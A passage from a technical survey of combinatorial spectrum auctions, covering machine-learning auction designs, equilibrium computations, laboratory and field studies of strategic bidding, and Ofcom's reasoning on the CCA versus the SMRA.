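| 99% | 9,816 | 7,978 | 1,838 |

The most aggressive version lowered the value of the marginal economy by 26, but it also lowered the total value by 47, so the bidder's profit fell. At 25%, profit rose by 24, almost entirely because the total value rose, which the strategy wasn't designed to achieve. The standard errors of these profits are about 95, so a difference of 24 could easily be due to chance.

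Results in the other markets were similar. In GSVM, overbidding by up to half the margin changed nothing. In LSVM, the national bidder's average profit fell from 19.9 to 14.0 when it overbid by 99% of the margin, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The experiment makes large gains from this kind of overbidding unlikely, at least for a national bidder. In a simple comparison of two averages, each with a standard error of 95, a gain would have to exceed about 265, or 14% of honest profit, to be statistically significant. The test is much weaker for regional bidders. Their average profit rose from 14.1 to as much as 16.5, but only a gain of nearly three-quarters of honest profit would have been significant. Brero and colleagues ran the same 50 sales under every strategy but used a test for independent samples. Comparing profits sale by sale, as they did for efficiency, could have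 detected smaller gains.

Many other lies remain untested. The simulated bidder never understates a value, although bidder 1 profited in a different example by reporting 0.9 for item Y instead of 1.1. The simulated bidder knows its rivals' values, but it applies a formula instead of searching for the most profitable lie, and it ignores what the auctioneer will ask next. No one simulated two bidders lying at once. The results are consistent with Assumption 1, but a bidder could still violate it with a lie that the experiment did not test.

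### Ranges instead of exact values

A telecoms company may need a long business analysis and board approval to say exactly what a bundle is worth. *iMLCA* therefore lets bidders answer with a lower and an upper bound. A bidder is truthful as long as its true value lies between the two bounds.

In each round, the auctioneer announces item prices and a provisional allocation, and bidders narrow their reported value ranges until one bundle is clearly their best at those prices. Suppose a bidder values one bundle at 5 to 9 and another at 4 to 8, and the bundles cost 3 and 1. Its profit would be 2 to 6 on the first and 3 to 7 on the second. If it prefers the second, it can raise that bundle's lower bound from 4 to 7.5. This guarantees a profit of at least 6.5, more than the first bundle could give, without revealing an exact value for either. In a later phase, bidders must narrow their ranges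 further, mainly on bundles that might be part of the final allocation.

The auctioneer chooses the allocation and calculates VCG payments from the lower bounds. This gives bidders a new reason to care about their rivals' answers. In the example with A, B and G, A pays the lower bound of G's value for the pair minus the lower bound of B's value for item 2. If both bounds equal the true values of 8 and 6, A pays 2. If B's lower bound is 5 instead, A pays 3. If G's is 7 and B's is exact, A pays 1. A would therefore like B to narrow its range and G to leave its range wide, although B and G can answer truthfully with either a narrow or a wide range.

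*iMLCA* proves that truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium under three assumptions. Two are the same as MLCA's, and the third is that, by the end of the auction, honest bidders' lower bounds on the bundles they win equal their true values. The auctioneer can get as close to this as it likes by requiring bidders to narrow their ranges. In the simulations, it accepted a gap of at most 0.5% between the upper and lower totals for the final allocation, and the lower total was on average no more than 0.1% below the true total.

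The auctioneer makes no comparable effort for the marginal economies, where wide ranges lower the payments. In MRVM, efficiency was 96.2%, almost the same as MLCA's, but revenue fell from 40.5% to 23.8% of the highest possible value. Assumption 1 is harder to defend here because the prices that prompt bidders to narrow their ranges depend on everyone's reports. *iMLCA* calls it implausible that a bidder could exploit this in practice, but gives no proof.

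In *iMLCA*'s simulations, one bidder reported exact values, wider ranges or the widest ranges possible while the others behaved as usual. That bidder's profit did not change significantly. The simulations did not combine wide ranges with false values. *iMLCA* warns that such tests cover one bidder's deviation from a baseline, not behaviour in equilibrium.

### Asking about prices again

MLCA's first questions concern random bundles, which real bidders may find very hard to value. In 2024, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues returned to demand queries with ML-CCA, which they designed to feel familiar to regulators who already use the CCA. As *Prices, Bids, Values* describes it, the auctioneer learns a valuation for each bidder from the bundles that bidder has requested so far. It then uses these valuations to look for item prices at which predicted total demand is as close as possible to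 the available supply.

The case for truthful answers in ML-CCA rests on the CCA's activity rules. Prices in ML-CCA can fall as well as rise, which causes problems for rules based on points, but its designers argued that a modified version of those rules would still work. The GARP rule doesn't require rising prices, so it needs no such change. This argument relies on an analogy with the CCA, where truthful bidding is itself a fragile equilibrium, and it doesn't prove that truthful bidding is an equilibrium of ML-CCA.

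A proof like MLCA's would fail for unrestricted valuations, because demand queries cannot guarantee an efficient allocation. *Prices, Bids, Values* proves that in some auctions demand queries cannot achieve an efficiency much above 50%, however many are asked, even if bidders also state their true values for every bundle they requested. A simplified version of its example has ten identical licences. Bidder 1 needs only one and values it at 100. Bidder 2 values nine at 84, all ten at 94, and fewer than nine at zero.

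The best allocation gives one licence to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a total value of 184. But bidder 2 never asks for nine, because it makes more profit on ten when the price per licence is below 9.4 and wants none when the price is higher. The auctioneer sees only bidder 1's request for one licence and bidder 2's request for ten. It can't grant both, so it achieves a total value of at most 100, or 54% of the best. One value query about nine licences would be enough to find the best allocation.

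MLHCA therefore switches to value queries after its price questions. The table compares the share of possible value that each design lost with honest bidders and 100 questions. The last column shows the loss in ML-CCA when bidders can also state their true values for all the bundles they requested, which can add up to 100 answers.

| Market | MLHCA | ML-CCA | ML-CCA, bids raised |
|---|---|---|---|
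| GSVM | 0.00% | 1.77% | 1.07% |
| LSVM | 0.04% | 8.36% | 3.61% |
| MRVM | 4.81% | 6.94% | 6.68% |

Switching from price questions to value questions can lead to a worse allocation. When a bidder asks for a bundle at some price, the auctioneer learns only that the bundle is worth at least that much to the bidder. Suppose the auctioneer knows from price questions that A and B each value their item at 3 or more, and G then reports a value of 8 for the pair. Because 8 beats the recorded total of 6, the auctioneer would give G the pair, although A and B value the items at 13 in total. In MLHCA, the auctioneer guards against this by first asking each bidder for its true value of the bundle it is currently winning. Without that question, efficiency in MRVM fell by 7.3 points at the switch and took 20 further rounds to recover.

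*Prices, Bids, Values* extends MLCA's equilibrium result only to the second phase, where truthful answers to the value queries are an ex-post equilibrium if Assumptions 1 and 2 hold. For the price questions, it relies on activity rules. The paper also proves that the learning algorithm can detect answers that no single valuation could explain, because the algorithm cannot fit them without error. A bidder who answers consistently according to a false valuation passes both this check and the GARP rule.

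The proof does not rule out manipulation in the first phase. If the auctioneer finds prices that clear the market, the auction ends without any value queries and computes payments from the prices at which bidders requested their bundles. When an ordinary clock auction stopped at prices of 5 and 5, A could lower its payment by keeping the clock running until B had bid 6. A has the same incentive in MLHCA, although the next prices would be harder to predict.

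### Added randomness and trained prices

The differentially private version of MLCA, also from 2024, has a proof of approximate truthfulness that does not assume honest bidding is always efficient. However, the randomness that makes it approximately truthful can also worsen the allocation, and its guarantee of a near-optimal allocation does not cover markets with as few bidders as MRVM.

The newest design simply assumes that bidders answer honestly. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present FastCombo, a program that learns by trial and error which prices to post so that an auction clears in as few rounds as possible. Each simulated bidder wants one bundle and asks for it whenever the price is no higher than the bidder's value for it. The paper deals with finding prices and treats the final allocation separately.

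One of its experiments shows why the assumption matters. Two bidders compete for one item, and their values are either 2 and 1, 4 and 3, or 6 and 5. The trained program opens at a price of about 3.5. If exactly one bidder wants the item, the auction ends. If neither does, the values must be 2 and 1, so the program lowers the price to about 1.5. If both do, it raises the price to about 5.9. With honest bidders, this takes 1.65 rounds on average, compared with 1.85 for an earlier method that tries to clear the market at once.

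Now suppose the winner pays the posted price and the values are 4 and 3. The stronger bidder can accept 3.5 for a profit of 0.5. If it refuses, the program wrongly infers that the values are 2 and 1 and drops the price to about 1.5, at which both bidders want the item. Honest bidders never give that sequence of answers, so the program's training did not cover it. If the next price is between 3 and 3.5, the stronger bidder gets the item for less than it would have paid by answering honestly. Paul Tosta and colleagues also leave open whether the method can handle large spectrum auctions.

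The papers on MLCA, iMLCA, MLHCA and FastCombo report only simulations, so there are no bidding records from real sales like those that regulators published after the British, Canadian and Austrian CCAs. Every result so far comes from software bidders that either answer honestly or deviate in a way the researchers chose.

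## How much efficiency manipulation costs: computation, laboratory and field estimates

Researchers can measure a simulated auction's efficiency because they choose the bidders' values. In a real sale, such as Austria's, companies keep their values secret, so researchers cannot tell from the published bids and payments whether the outcome was efficient.

Even when the values are known, a bad allocation can have several causes. Giving the pair to G instead of splitting it between A and B has an efficiency of 62%. This could happen because A and B each bid only 3.5, hoping the other would pay more, or because B never worked out what item 2 was worth and made no bid, so A's honest bid of 7 lost to G's honest bid of 8. Prices can also cause inefficiency. In the example with ten licences, no price per licence would lead bidder 2 to ask for nine, so efficiency stayed at 54% even with honest bidders.

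One way to separate these causes is to run the same auction twice on the same values, once with honest bidders and once with strategic ones. If the two efficiencies are $E_h$ and $E_s$, the total loss is

$$1 - E_s = (1 - E_h) + (E_h - E_s).$$

The first bracket is the loss from missing bids and unsuitable prices or rules, and the second is the loss from manipulation. The second can be negative, as when A's lie under the greedy rule raised efficiency from 62% to 100%.

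### Worst-case bounds

Computer scientists often ask how inefficient an equilibrium can be, whatever the bidders' values. The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, uses the inverse, the fraction of the highest possible total value that every equilibrium is guaranteed to reach.

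Hartline works through an auction of $m$ items in which each bidder wants one fixed bundle, the auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total, and winners pay what they bid. Each of $m$ local bidders wants a different item and values it at 1. Two global bidders each want all $m$ items and value the set at 1.

Suppose both global bidders bid 1 and all the local bidders bid zero. One global bidder wins and makes no profit. If it bid less, it would lose to the other global bidder. A local bidder acting alone would have to bid at least 1 to win, which would leave it no profit either. Nobody can gain by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium. The resulting allocation has a total value of 1, whereas giving each local bidder its item would yield $m$. Efficiency is therefore $1/m$, or about 1% with 98 items.

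The entire loss comes from understated bids, since the local bidders would have won by bidding their true values, or even just slightly more than $1/m$ each. Their low bids are still part of an equilibrium because no local bidder can gain by raising its bid alone.

To prove that no equilibrium of this kind is worse, let $c_i$ be the lowest bid with which bidder $i$ would win, given the other bids. A bidder who knows those bids can make a profit of $v_i - c_i$ by bidding $c_i$, so its equilibrium profit $u_i$ must be at least that much. Let $O$ be the set of bidders who win in the efficient allocation, and $V^*$ their total value. Adding up the profits gives

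$$\sum_i u_i + \sum_{i \in O} c_i \ge V^*.$$

Suppose that the seller's revenue $R$ is always at least a share $\mu$ of the total $c_i$ of any compatible set of bidders. The second sum is then at most $R/\mu$. Profits and revenue add up to the equilibrium's total value $W$, so $W/\mu \ge V^*$, and efficiency is at least $\mu$. In a single-item auction, $\mu$ is 1. In the example, revenue is 1 while the local bidders' $c_i$ add up to $m$, so $\mu$ can be no higher than $1/m$, and Hartline reports that it is never lower. Competition between the global bidders sets a price of 1, which does not reflect the value lost by excluding $m$ other bidders.

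If bidders are unsure what their rivals will bid, the guarantee is multiplied by a further $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. An auctioneer can improve it by ranking bids by their amount divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle, then going down the list and accepting each one that doesn't conflict with those already accepted. With 100 items, a global bid of 1 then scores 0.1, so a local bidder can win with a bid just above 0.1, and the bad equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. The guarantee under uncertainty rises from $0.63/m$ to $0.63/\sqrt{m}$, which for 100 items is an increase from 0.6% to 6.3%. Apart from a constant factor, this method of proof cannot give a better guarantee for any auction in which winners pay their bids.

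Despite its better guarantee under strategic bidding, the ranking rule can lose efficiency when bidders are honest. It then guarantees only $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the best total, while accepting the highest total always finds the efficient allocation.

### Computing equilibria

To predict how much value an auction will usually lose, rather than bound the worst case, researchers need to find the bids that bidders with particular beliefs would make. Bosshard and colleagues developed an algorithm that computes approximate Bayes–Nash equilibria of sealed combinatorial auctions, along with a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much any bidder could gain on average by changing its bid.

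The algorithm starts with truthful strategies. For each value on a grid, it searches for the bid that earns the highest average profit against thousands of random draws of the rivals' values. It then moves each strategy part of the way towards these best replies and repeats until the remaining gains are small.

Simplifying the search in this way can produce a false equilibrium. Bosshard and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that allows only bids of zero. It would immediately find an "equilibrium" because it had ruled out every deviation. Their algorithm therefore has a separate verification phase, which allows any bid and covers every possible value, including those between grid points.

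Take a bidder who wants one bundle, and let $w$ and $w'$ be two neighbouring values on the grid. For verification, the bidder makes the same bid $b$ at $w$ and at every value between the two. With a fixed bid, its expected profit $\bar u(v,b)$ is its chance of winning times its value $v$, minus its expected payment. On a graph, this is a straight line. The best achievable profit $\bar u^*(v)$ is the highest of many such lines, so it curves upwards and never rises above the straight line connecting its values at $w$ and $w'$. The most the bidder could gain anywhere in the interval is therefore at most

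$$\max\{\bar u^*(w)-\bar u(w,b),\;\; \bar u^*(w')-\bar u(w',b)\}.$$

Checking two points covers every value between them, apart from sampling and search errors in the simulation. The largest result over all intervals and bidders is $\varepsilon$. A similar argument works for bidders who want several bundles. The proof requires bidders' values to be independent. When they are not, the algorithm can only estimate $\varepsilon$.

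The verification phase can also measure how much a bidder could gain by deviating from truthful bidding. In Goeree and Lien's setting with two local bidders and one global bidder, if local bidder 2 is truthful under the VCG-nearest rule, local bidder 1 does best to bid 0.25 below its value. This raises its expected profit by $1/64$, or about 0.016. The algorithm would report a gain of at least $1/64$ for truthful bidding, far above its target of 0.00001 for an equilibrium.

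Bosshard and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 versions of this three-bidder auction, with four payment rules and different assumptions about the local bidders' values. It reached the target in all 800 runs, with a median time of 107 seconds. The bids it found differed by less than 0.004 from those given by the known formulas, except in one case. There, the comparison revealed an error in the published formula, which Ausubel and Baranov then corrected.

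They also solved an auction with eight items and six bidders. Each of the four local bidders wanted either of two overlapping pairs of items, with values between 0 and 1. Each of the two global bidders wanted either of two separate sets of four, with values between 0 and 2. A bidder could gain at most 0.0019 by deviating from the computed equilibrium. Computing the equilibrium took nearly 4,000 processor-hours under the VCG-nearest rule and about 200 when winners paid their bids.

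Under the VCG-nearest rule, bids were close to true values overall, but a global bidder with a high value for one set often bid more than its value for the other, for the same reason that A bid falsely for the pair. When winners paid their bids, bidders understated their values much more. Local bidders often bid almost nothing for the pair they valued less, relying on others to beat the global bidders.

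Bosshard and colleagues report these strategies without calculating efficiency, and larger misreports don't necessarily cause larger losses. For example, if every bidder halved all its bids, the auctioneer would choose the same allocation. In the three-bidder auction with independent values, the known VCG-nearest equilibrium loses about 2% of the possible value. That loss comes entirely from misreporting, because the bidders know their values and bid on every bundle they want, and the auctioneer finds the best allocation for the reported bids.

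### Learning agents in a clock auction

Auctions with several rounds are harder to solve because a strategy must specify a bid after every possible history. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) had software bidders learn by repeatedly playing a small clock auction. They used this method to study a rule for handling several bidders who want to reduce their demand at once.

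In this auction, as in some real spectrum sales, the auctioneer refuses any reduction that would leave demand for a licence type below supply. The auction offers one full licence and four partial licences, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. Two bidders have each been bidding for three partial licences, and the price of each has risen from $7 million to $7.72 million. The full licence still costs $12 million, so it is now cheaper per unit of bandwidth, and both bidders may want to replace two of their partial licences with it.

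Demand for partial licences is six and supply is four, so the auctioneer can accept only two of the four requested reductions. D'Eon and colleagues compare two ways of choosing which to accept.

- **By bidder.** The auctioneer picks one bidder at random and processes its whole request. That bidder switches to the full licence, the other keeps three partial licences, and everything is sold.
- **By licence.** The auctioneer processes the four single-licence reductions in random order. In two cases out of three, each bidder loses one partial licence. Neither has then freed enough activity points to bid on the full licence, which goes unsold.

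The bidders' values follow the same model as the simulated Canadian auction used to test MLCA. These values rise steeply around a critical amount of spectrum, so losing a single licence can greatly reduce the value of a bidder's package. Each bidder has between one and seven possible valuations and knows only its own.

d'Eon and colleagues carried out 1,000 training runs across 25 sets of values, both rules and two learning algorithms. For each run, they calculated how much each bidder could gain by switching to its best reply. In 904 runs no bidder could gain anything, so the bidders had reached an exact equilibrium. The researchers discarded 24 runs in which the total gain was too large.

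When bidders had at least three possible valuations, processing reductions by licence could lead to longer auctions, higher revenue and lower total value. Under this rule, bidders learned to avoid switching at the same time, and no equilibrium involved a random draw. They often bid on the partial licences for longer, which raised prices. Processing reductions by bidder made trying to switch less risky, because the auctioneer would process a bidder's whole request or none of it. When both bidders tried to switch, the auction ended at once.

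d'Eon and colleagues also simulated straightforward bidders, who ignore the risk that the auctioneer will process only part of their request. They behave the same way under either rule, so the auctions are equally long. The by-licence rule then often leaves a licence unsold, which makes the by-bidder rule look better for revenue. A regulator relying on this simulation would have ranked the two rules the wrong way round on revenue. Both methods favour the by-bidder rule on total value, although for different reasons. With straightforward bidders, value is lost because the rules leave licences unsold, without any strategic behaviour.

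The ranking depends on the number of bidders. With three bidders and a fifth partial licence, the by-bidder rule led to longer auctions, higher revenue and higher total value. That result is less certain because d'Eon and colleagues could check for profitable deviations in only 46 of 100 runs of the better algorithm. With only one possible valuation per bidder, the difference between the rules disappeared. Because the outcomes are given as ranges across equilibria, the study does not support a single percentage for the efficiency lost to strategic bidding.

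During training, they also penalized bidders slightly for choosing less profitable bundles, so that bidders would bid straightforwardly when two choices earned the same. Without the penalty, a bidder with no chance of winning might drop out at once or keep raising its rival's price. The penalty makes the results easier to interpret, but it discourages the spiteful bidding that matters in the CCA.

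### People in the laboratory

Experimenters assign values to the participants in laboratory auctions, so they can calculate efficiency while real people decide how to bid. Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf (2013), in *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?*, compared the CCA with the simultaneous multiple-round auction it was meant to improve on. They used one set of values that resembled a sale of a single frequency band and another that resembled a sale of several bands. Such sales can offer thousands of possible bundles.

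The CCA was significantly less efficient than the older auction in the multi-band sale, and it raised less revenue in both. Bichler and colleagues attribute this to missing bids. Participants bid on only a fraction of the bundles they valued, choosing those whose items complemented each other or that looked most profitable after the clock phase. Missing bids can also explain the low revenue, as in the simulated CCA.

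The experiment shows that the CCA can perform worse than a simpler auction, but it does not establish that participants lied. They may still have withheld some bids strategically, since this looks the same as skipping bids to save effort.

In *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom explain why the number of bids matters less than which bundles they cover. They identify the bundles needed for an efficient allocation and show that an ascending auction reaches such an allocation if bidders bid aggressively on those bundles. As they expected, participants in their experiments made only a few significant bids. They also found support for using automated bidders to predict in which settings an auction would perform better or worse.

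In a follow-up, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2013) tested auctions in which bidders gained from winning several items because the items shared fixed costs. A program that bid straightforwardly often predicted the auction's performance well, so straightforward bidding can describe how people bid even when it is not an equilibrium. d'Eon and colleagues' result concerns bidders who have learned to exploit the rules, as a company with expert advisers and billions at stake might.

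### Inferring values from Canadian bids

To estimate efficiency in a real auction, researchers have to infer bidders' values from their bids. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* to predict how Canada's 2023 sale of 3800 MHz spectrum would have gone under different rules. The sale was a clock auction in which 20 bidders won 4,099 licences.

The value estimates assume that bidders are straightforward and use the same revealed-preference reasoning as the CCA's activity rules. The method compares each bundle a company requested with the other bundles it bid on during the auction and had enough activity points to request. A linear program then looks for values that keep two things small: the contradictions between these choices and the extra value assigned to combinations of licences. It also assumes that each additional licence of the same type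 is worth no more than the one before.

Real bidders sometimes reduced their demand for a licence and later raised it again. Jalili Shani and colleagues regard this as a typical sign of strategic behaviour. They remove these reversals from the data before estimating values, because the program could not otherwise find a solution.

The method therefore cannot measure how much efficiency is lost to manipulation such as demand reduction, which would require evidence from outside the bids. For example, bidder 1 in a clock auction for two licences might value each at 10 but ask for only one, leaving the other to bidder 2, who values it at 8. True efficiency is then 18/20, or 90%. But bidder 1 never bid on two licences, so the program would not consider that bundle, and the result would look fully efficient.

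Jalili Shani and colleagues checked the estimated values by simulating the auction with straightforward bidders. For four of the five companies they examined, the final bundles matched the real ones exactly, and for the fifth, TELUS, the match was close. The simulation ended sooner than the real auction and raised 1.90 billion Canadian dollars, 6% less than the 2.03 billion they use as actual revenue. Elsewhere they put actual revenue at 2.16 billion, which would make the shortfall 12%. Lower prices are expected because the method looks for the lowest values that fit the bids.

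A close match is weak evidence that bidders were honest, because the values came from the same bids that the simulation reproduces. If bidders had reduced their demand, values estimated from their bids would be distorted but could reproduce the reduced demand just as well. The same procedure, applied to Canada's 2021 auction of 3500 MHz spectrum, again matched four of five companies exactly, but it also tested the values on the data used to estimate them.

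The study then simulates a new rule that lets companies pay less for a licence if they promise to build their networks faster. Revenue falls by about 16%, and 3.3 million more people gain coverage within five years. These predictions assume that companies would also bid straightforwardly under the new rule, the same assumption that led to the wrong revenue ranking in d'Eon and colleagues' two-bidder auction.

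### Comparing the sizes

The table compares the losses from strategic bidding with losses in simulations where every submitted bid was honest. It also includes results from earlier sections.

| Auction and behaviour | Value lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Winners pay their bids, 98 items, worst-case example | 99% | Understated bids |
| Uniform price, two units, each bidder seeks one | 25% | Understated demand |
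| CCA, two bidders, one defending itself against predatory bids | 4.6% | Understated demand |
| VCG-nearest, two local bidders and one global | 2% | Understated bids |
| CCA, two partly quiet bidders | 0.8% | Exaggerated demand |
| Simulated CCA, 18 licences (LSVM), no final bids | 17.6% | Missing bids |
| Simulated CCA, 18 licences (LSVM), many final bids | 0.1% | Missing bids |
| Simulated CCA, 98 licences (MRVM), many final bids | 5.8% | Missing bids |

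The worst case is far from the other figures because it depends on 98 local bidders all giving up together. In the small models of core-selecting auctions and the CCA, the losses are mostly a few per cent, though the loss is 20% for some pairs of values in Janssen and Kasberger's CCA equilibrium. Demand reduction can cause much larger losses when a whole unit goes to the wrong bidder. In the test of MLCA, overbidding by a well-informed national bidder changed total value by at most 0.5%.

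Missing bids can cost as much as lies, or more, which fits the laboratory results.

The percentages cannot be added because they come from different auctions with different values. Strategic behaviour can also affect how many bids people make. In the equilibrium models that isolate lying, bidders compete for at most a few bundles or for shares of a single good, while the simulations with 98 licences assume honest bids. A company in a large spectrum auction has to decide both which bundles to value and whether to report those values truthfully, and neither set of figures measures the combined effect of these decisions.

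## Why auctioneers still rely on truthful bidding

An auctioneer never sees the bidders' values, so it has to treat their bids as values, even when it knows that truthful bidding is not an equilibrium of its auction. Regulators have acknowledged in their papers that companies may manipulate their bids, but have mostly answered that manipulation is difficult and that other formats have problems too.

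### What depends on honest bids

The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. That allocation is efficient only if the reports are true or their errors don't change which allocation is chosen. Activity rules and MLCA's method for learning valuations both assume that all of a bidder's answers reflect one fixed valuation.

Regulators may also use bids to decide policy. In Britain's 2013 sale of 4G spectrum, Ofcom wanted either a new company or H3G, the smallest national operator, to win enough spectrum to compete. Myers explains in *The innovative use of spectrum floors in the UK 4G auction* that Ofcom used the bids to choose which portfolio of frequencies to reserve, rather than fixing it in advance. A larger operator that exaggerated its value for one portfolio might therefore have caused the auction to reserve another.

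Researchers who compare auction formats often assume truthful bidding because they have no practical alternative. One recent attempt to compute equilibrium strategies for a multi-round auction covered three bidders and nine items, while Canada's 2023 sale had 4,099 licences. Jalili Shani and colleagues therefore assume straightforward bidding in their own simulations, although they cite Beltrán (2016), who found frequent departures from it in Canadian auctions. They also describe how Newman and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,300 simulations of the American incentive auction of 2016–17, in which television stations sold their spectrum at falling prices. The simulated stations bid truthfully. This is a good assumption for the owner of a single station, who can only accept the current price or leave, but a weaker one for an owner of several stations.

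The assumption helps bidders decide how to prepare. If truthful bidding is best, a company can spend its time valuing bundles instead of guessing what its rivals will bid. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, lists "natural incentives to adopt bidding strategies that reflect true valuations" as one of the advantages of the combinatorial clock auction.

The same reasoning led Ofcom to reject a CCA in which winners pay their own bids. In *PSSR*, its November 2014 consultation on the sale of the 2.3 and 3.4 GHz bands, Ofcom argued that such a rule would force each bidder to predict its rivals' bids on every package, and that wrong predictions could make the result inefficient. In Ausubel and Baranov's small model, charging winners their own bids produced the efficient allocation more often than the VCG-nearest rule did. But the bidders in that model knew the distribution of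 their rivals' values and had already worked out the equilibrium, a task Ofcom wanted to spare real companies.

Truthful bidding also takes work. Ofcom acknowledged that companies find it hard to value a licence over 20 years, and that a bidding team in a combinatorial clock auction has to get its full valuations approved in advance. If a company changes its strategy or budget during the clock phase, the activity rule may prevent it from submitting the final bids it wants.

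### How Ofcom judged the risk of manipulation

One of Ofcom's aims for the sale was that "bidders should not feel that they would have bid differently" after seeing the result. This is a stronger requirement than ex-post equilibrium, which rules out regret only when rivals also bid truthfully.

Ofcom told bidders that, in theory, the CCA creates "reasonable incentives for straightforward bidding". It proposed to strengthen these incentives with a final price cap. Like Canada's 2014 rule, the cap uses the last clock prices to limit final bids on other packages. This gives bidders a reason to ask for the package they really want before the clock stops. If the clock clears the market exactly, the cap also guarantees that every bidder wins its final clock package.

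If some lots are left over, a bidder can still protect itself with a "knock-out bid". Suppose its final package costs 50 and two lots remain unsold at a clock price of 5 each. Rivals can offer at most 10 for the unsold lots and at most 50 for the lots in the bidder's package. The bidder is therefore certain to win its package if it raises its bid from 50 to just over 60 and leaves its bids on other packages unchanged.

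Ofcom presented this certainty as an advantage because bidders could secure the spectrum they wanted without revealing their full valuations. But those valuations help set the other winners' payments. The cap therefore encourages honest bids in the clock phase but removes a reason to bid honestly afterwards.

Ofcom recognised that certainty could also encourage "risk-free bids" aimed at raising a rival's price. (Janssen and Kasberger point to an earlier passage about this concern in a 2012 Ofcom document on the 4G auction.) Ofcom gave three reasons to expect only a limited effect.

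The first was that such bids cannot push payments above the final clock prices unless some lots are unsold. That is correct, but payments under honest bidding can be well below the clock prices. In Levin and Skrzypacz's example, predatory bidding raised bidder 1's payment by 64%, and the payment still did not exceed the clock price.

Ofcom's second reason was that the caps keep final bids in line with a bidder's choices in the clock phase. The predatory bidder in the example met this condition too, because it had exaggerated its demand throughout that phase. Ofcom's third reason was that a bidder who asks for a package it doesn't want may be left with it when the clock stops. Exaggerating demand carries this risk if the bidder cannot tell how close the clock is to stopping. Ofcom had published total demand after each round in its earlier CCAs, but now proposed to hide it, partly so that bidders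 could not safely exaggerate their demand.

Bidders could still learn from how long the clock ran. Ofcom also planned to announce the number of unsold lots before the final round so that bidders could calculate their knock-out bids. It accepted that this might help them drive up prices, but considered the extra certainty more valuable.

### Why Ofcom chose another format

Ofcom compared the CCA with an improved simultaneous multiple-round auction, which it calls the SMRA. The table shows which format Ofcom thought carried the greater risk of each problem.

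| Problem | Greater risk in |
|---|---|
| Spectrum goes unsold although somebody wants it | SMRA |
| Strategic bidding keeps prices artificially low | SMRA |
| Bidders cannot easily bid for the spectrum they prefer | SMRA |
| Companies struggle to agree on a bidding strategy internally | CCA |
| Bidders don't know what they will pay until the end | CCA |
| The result surprises bidders or seems unfair | CCA |

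Ofcom considered either format good enough. It preferred the SMRA for this sale because it expected simpler demand than in 2013, when it believed the two bands on offer might strongly complement each other. For 2.3 and 3.4 GHz, it assumed that complementarities would arise mainly because bidders needed a minimum amount of spectrum within each band for it to be useful. It therefore proposed to let bidders state a minimum of up to 20 MHz per band, below which they would win nothing in that band.

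Even this small concession to package bidding could be manipulated. A bidder with a large minimum could place large bids that had little chance of winning, just to push up prices, so Ofcom limited the minimum to 20 MHz. Ofcom also wanted to make it risky for a bidder to drive up prices in one band and then leave. It proposed that if withdrawn bids left any lots unsold, a bidder who had withdrawn should pay the full price of every lot it had given up, even if only some of them stayed unsold.

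Two of the CCA's designers took different sides in the debate. Ausubel's company, Power Auctions, called Ofcom's changes to the SMRA "half-way measures" and considered the full CCA superior. Auctionomics, a consultancy co-founded by Paul Milgrom, replied that the choice should depend on the circumstances of each sale and that Ofcom had overlooked some of the CCA's disadvantages.

In *Public Sector Spectrum Release* (2015), Ofcom confirmed its choice of the SMRA, judging that the CCA's additional complexity was not justified for that sale. In 2018 it proposed a design based on the CCA for another sale. Telefónica UK, which had "grave concerns" about the proposal, commissioned a review of it and submitted the review to Ofcom.

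Ofcom used an SMRA to sell the 700 MHz and 3.6–3.8 GHz bands in March 2021. The economics consultancy Oxera reported in *5G spectrum* (2021) that prices appeared lower than some commentators had expected. Demand reduction could explain this, but so could the rule that no operator could hold more than 37% of all mobile spectrum.

### Is it reasonable to expect honest bids?

The best argument for accepting an imperfect incentive to bid truthfully is that the practical alternatives have imperfect incentives too. Clock auctions with one price per item encourage large bidders to ask for less than they want, and auctions in which winners pay their bids encourage everyone to bid below their values. Janssen and Kasberger criticize the CCA but say that their results are not enough to reject it, because they do not offer a clearly better auction.

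A second argument is that bidders usually need information about their rivals to lie profitably, and even a well-calculated lie may earn little. In the simulations based on the French 5G sale, the best reply to honest rivals raised a bidder's gain by only about 7%.

Misjudged strategic bids can also be expensive. In Janssen and Karamychev's example, bidders who tried to raise each other's payments risked winning spectrum they could not use. A company that bids honestly may miss a chance to raise its rivals' payments, but under VCG payments it never pays more than it values its bundle.

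These arguments assume that bidders know little and could win any bundle they bid on. In a large spectrum sale, bidders may know a lot, because the same few operators meet in sale after sale and can observe each other's networks, customers and existing spectrum. Ofcom also planned to publish the number and names of the bidders before its auction, whichever format it chose.

An operator that bids in a combinatorial clock auction only once in ten years can still hire people who have experience with many of them. NERA argued that tactical bidding is sometimes profitable, while Ofcom suggested that better preparation could make bidding more truthful. Both can be right, because a company that prepares can state its values more accurately but also learns when doing so is unprofitable.

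There is least reason to expect truthful bidding in the final round of a CCA, where a bidder can make a bid that cannot win without risking an expensive mistake. Janssen and Kasberger trace the problem to two principles of auction design that Ausubel set out in 2004: a winner's price should depend only on its rivals' bids, and an auction should reveal as much information as possible during bidding. The CCA is designed to follow both. But information about rivals also helps a bidder raise what those rivals pay, so following both can make the outcome inefficient.

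### Guarantees weaker than strategyproofness

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a standard for auctions in which lying may pay in a small market but not in a large one. Suppose there are $n$ bidders, and a bidder's rivals draw their reports independently from some probability distribution $m$ that gives every possible valuation a chance. An auction is strategyproof in the large if, for every such $m$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number $n_0$ such that in all auctions with $n \ge n_0$ bidders,

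$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[u_i(v_i, \hat v_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_m\big[u_i(\hat v_i, \hat v_{-i})\big] - \varepsilon$$

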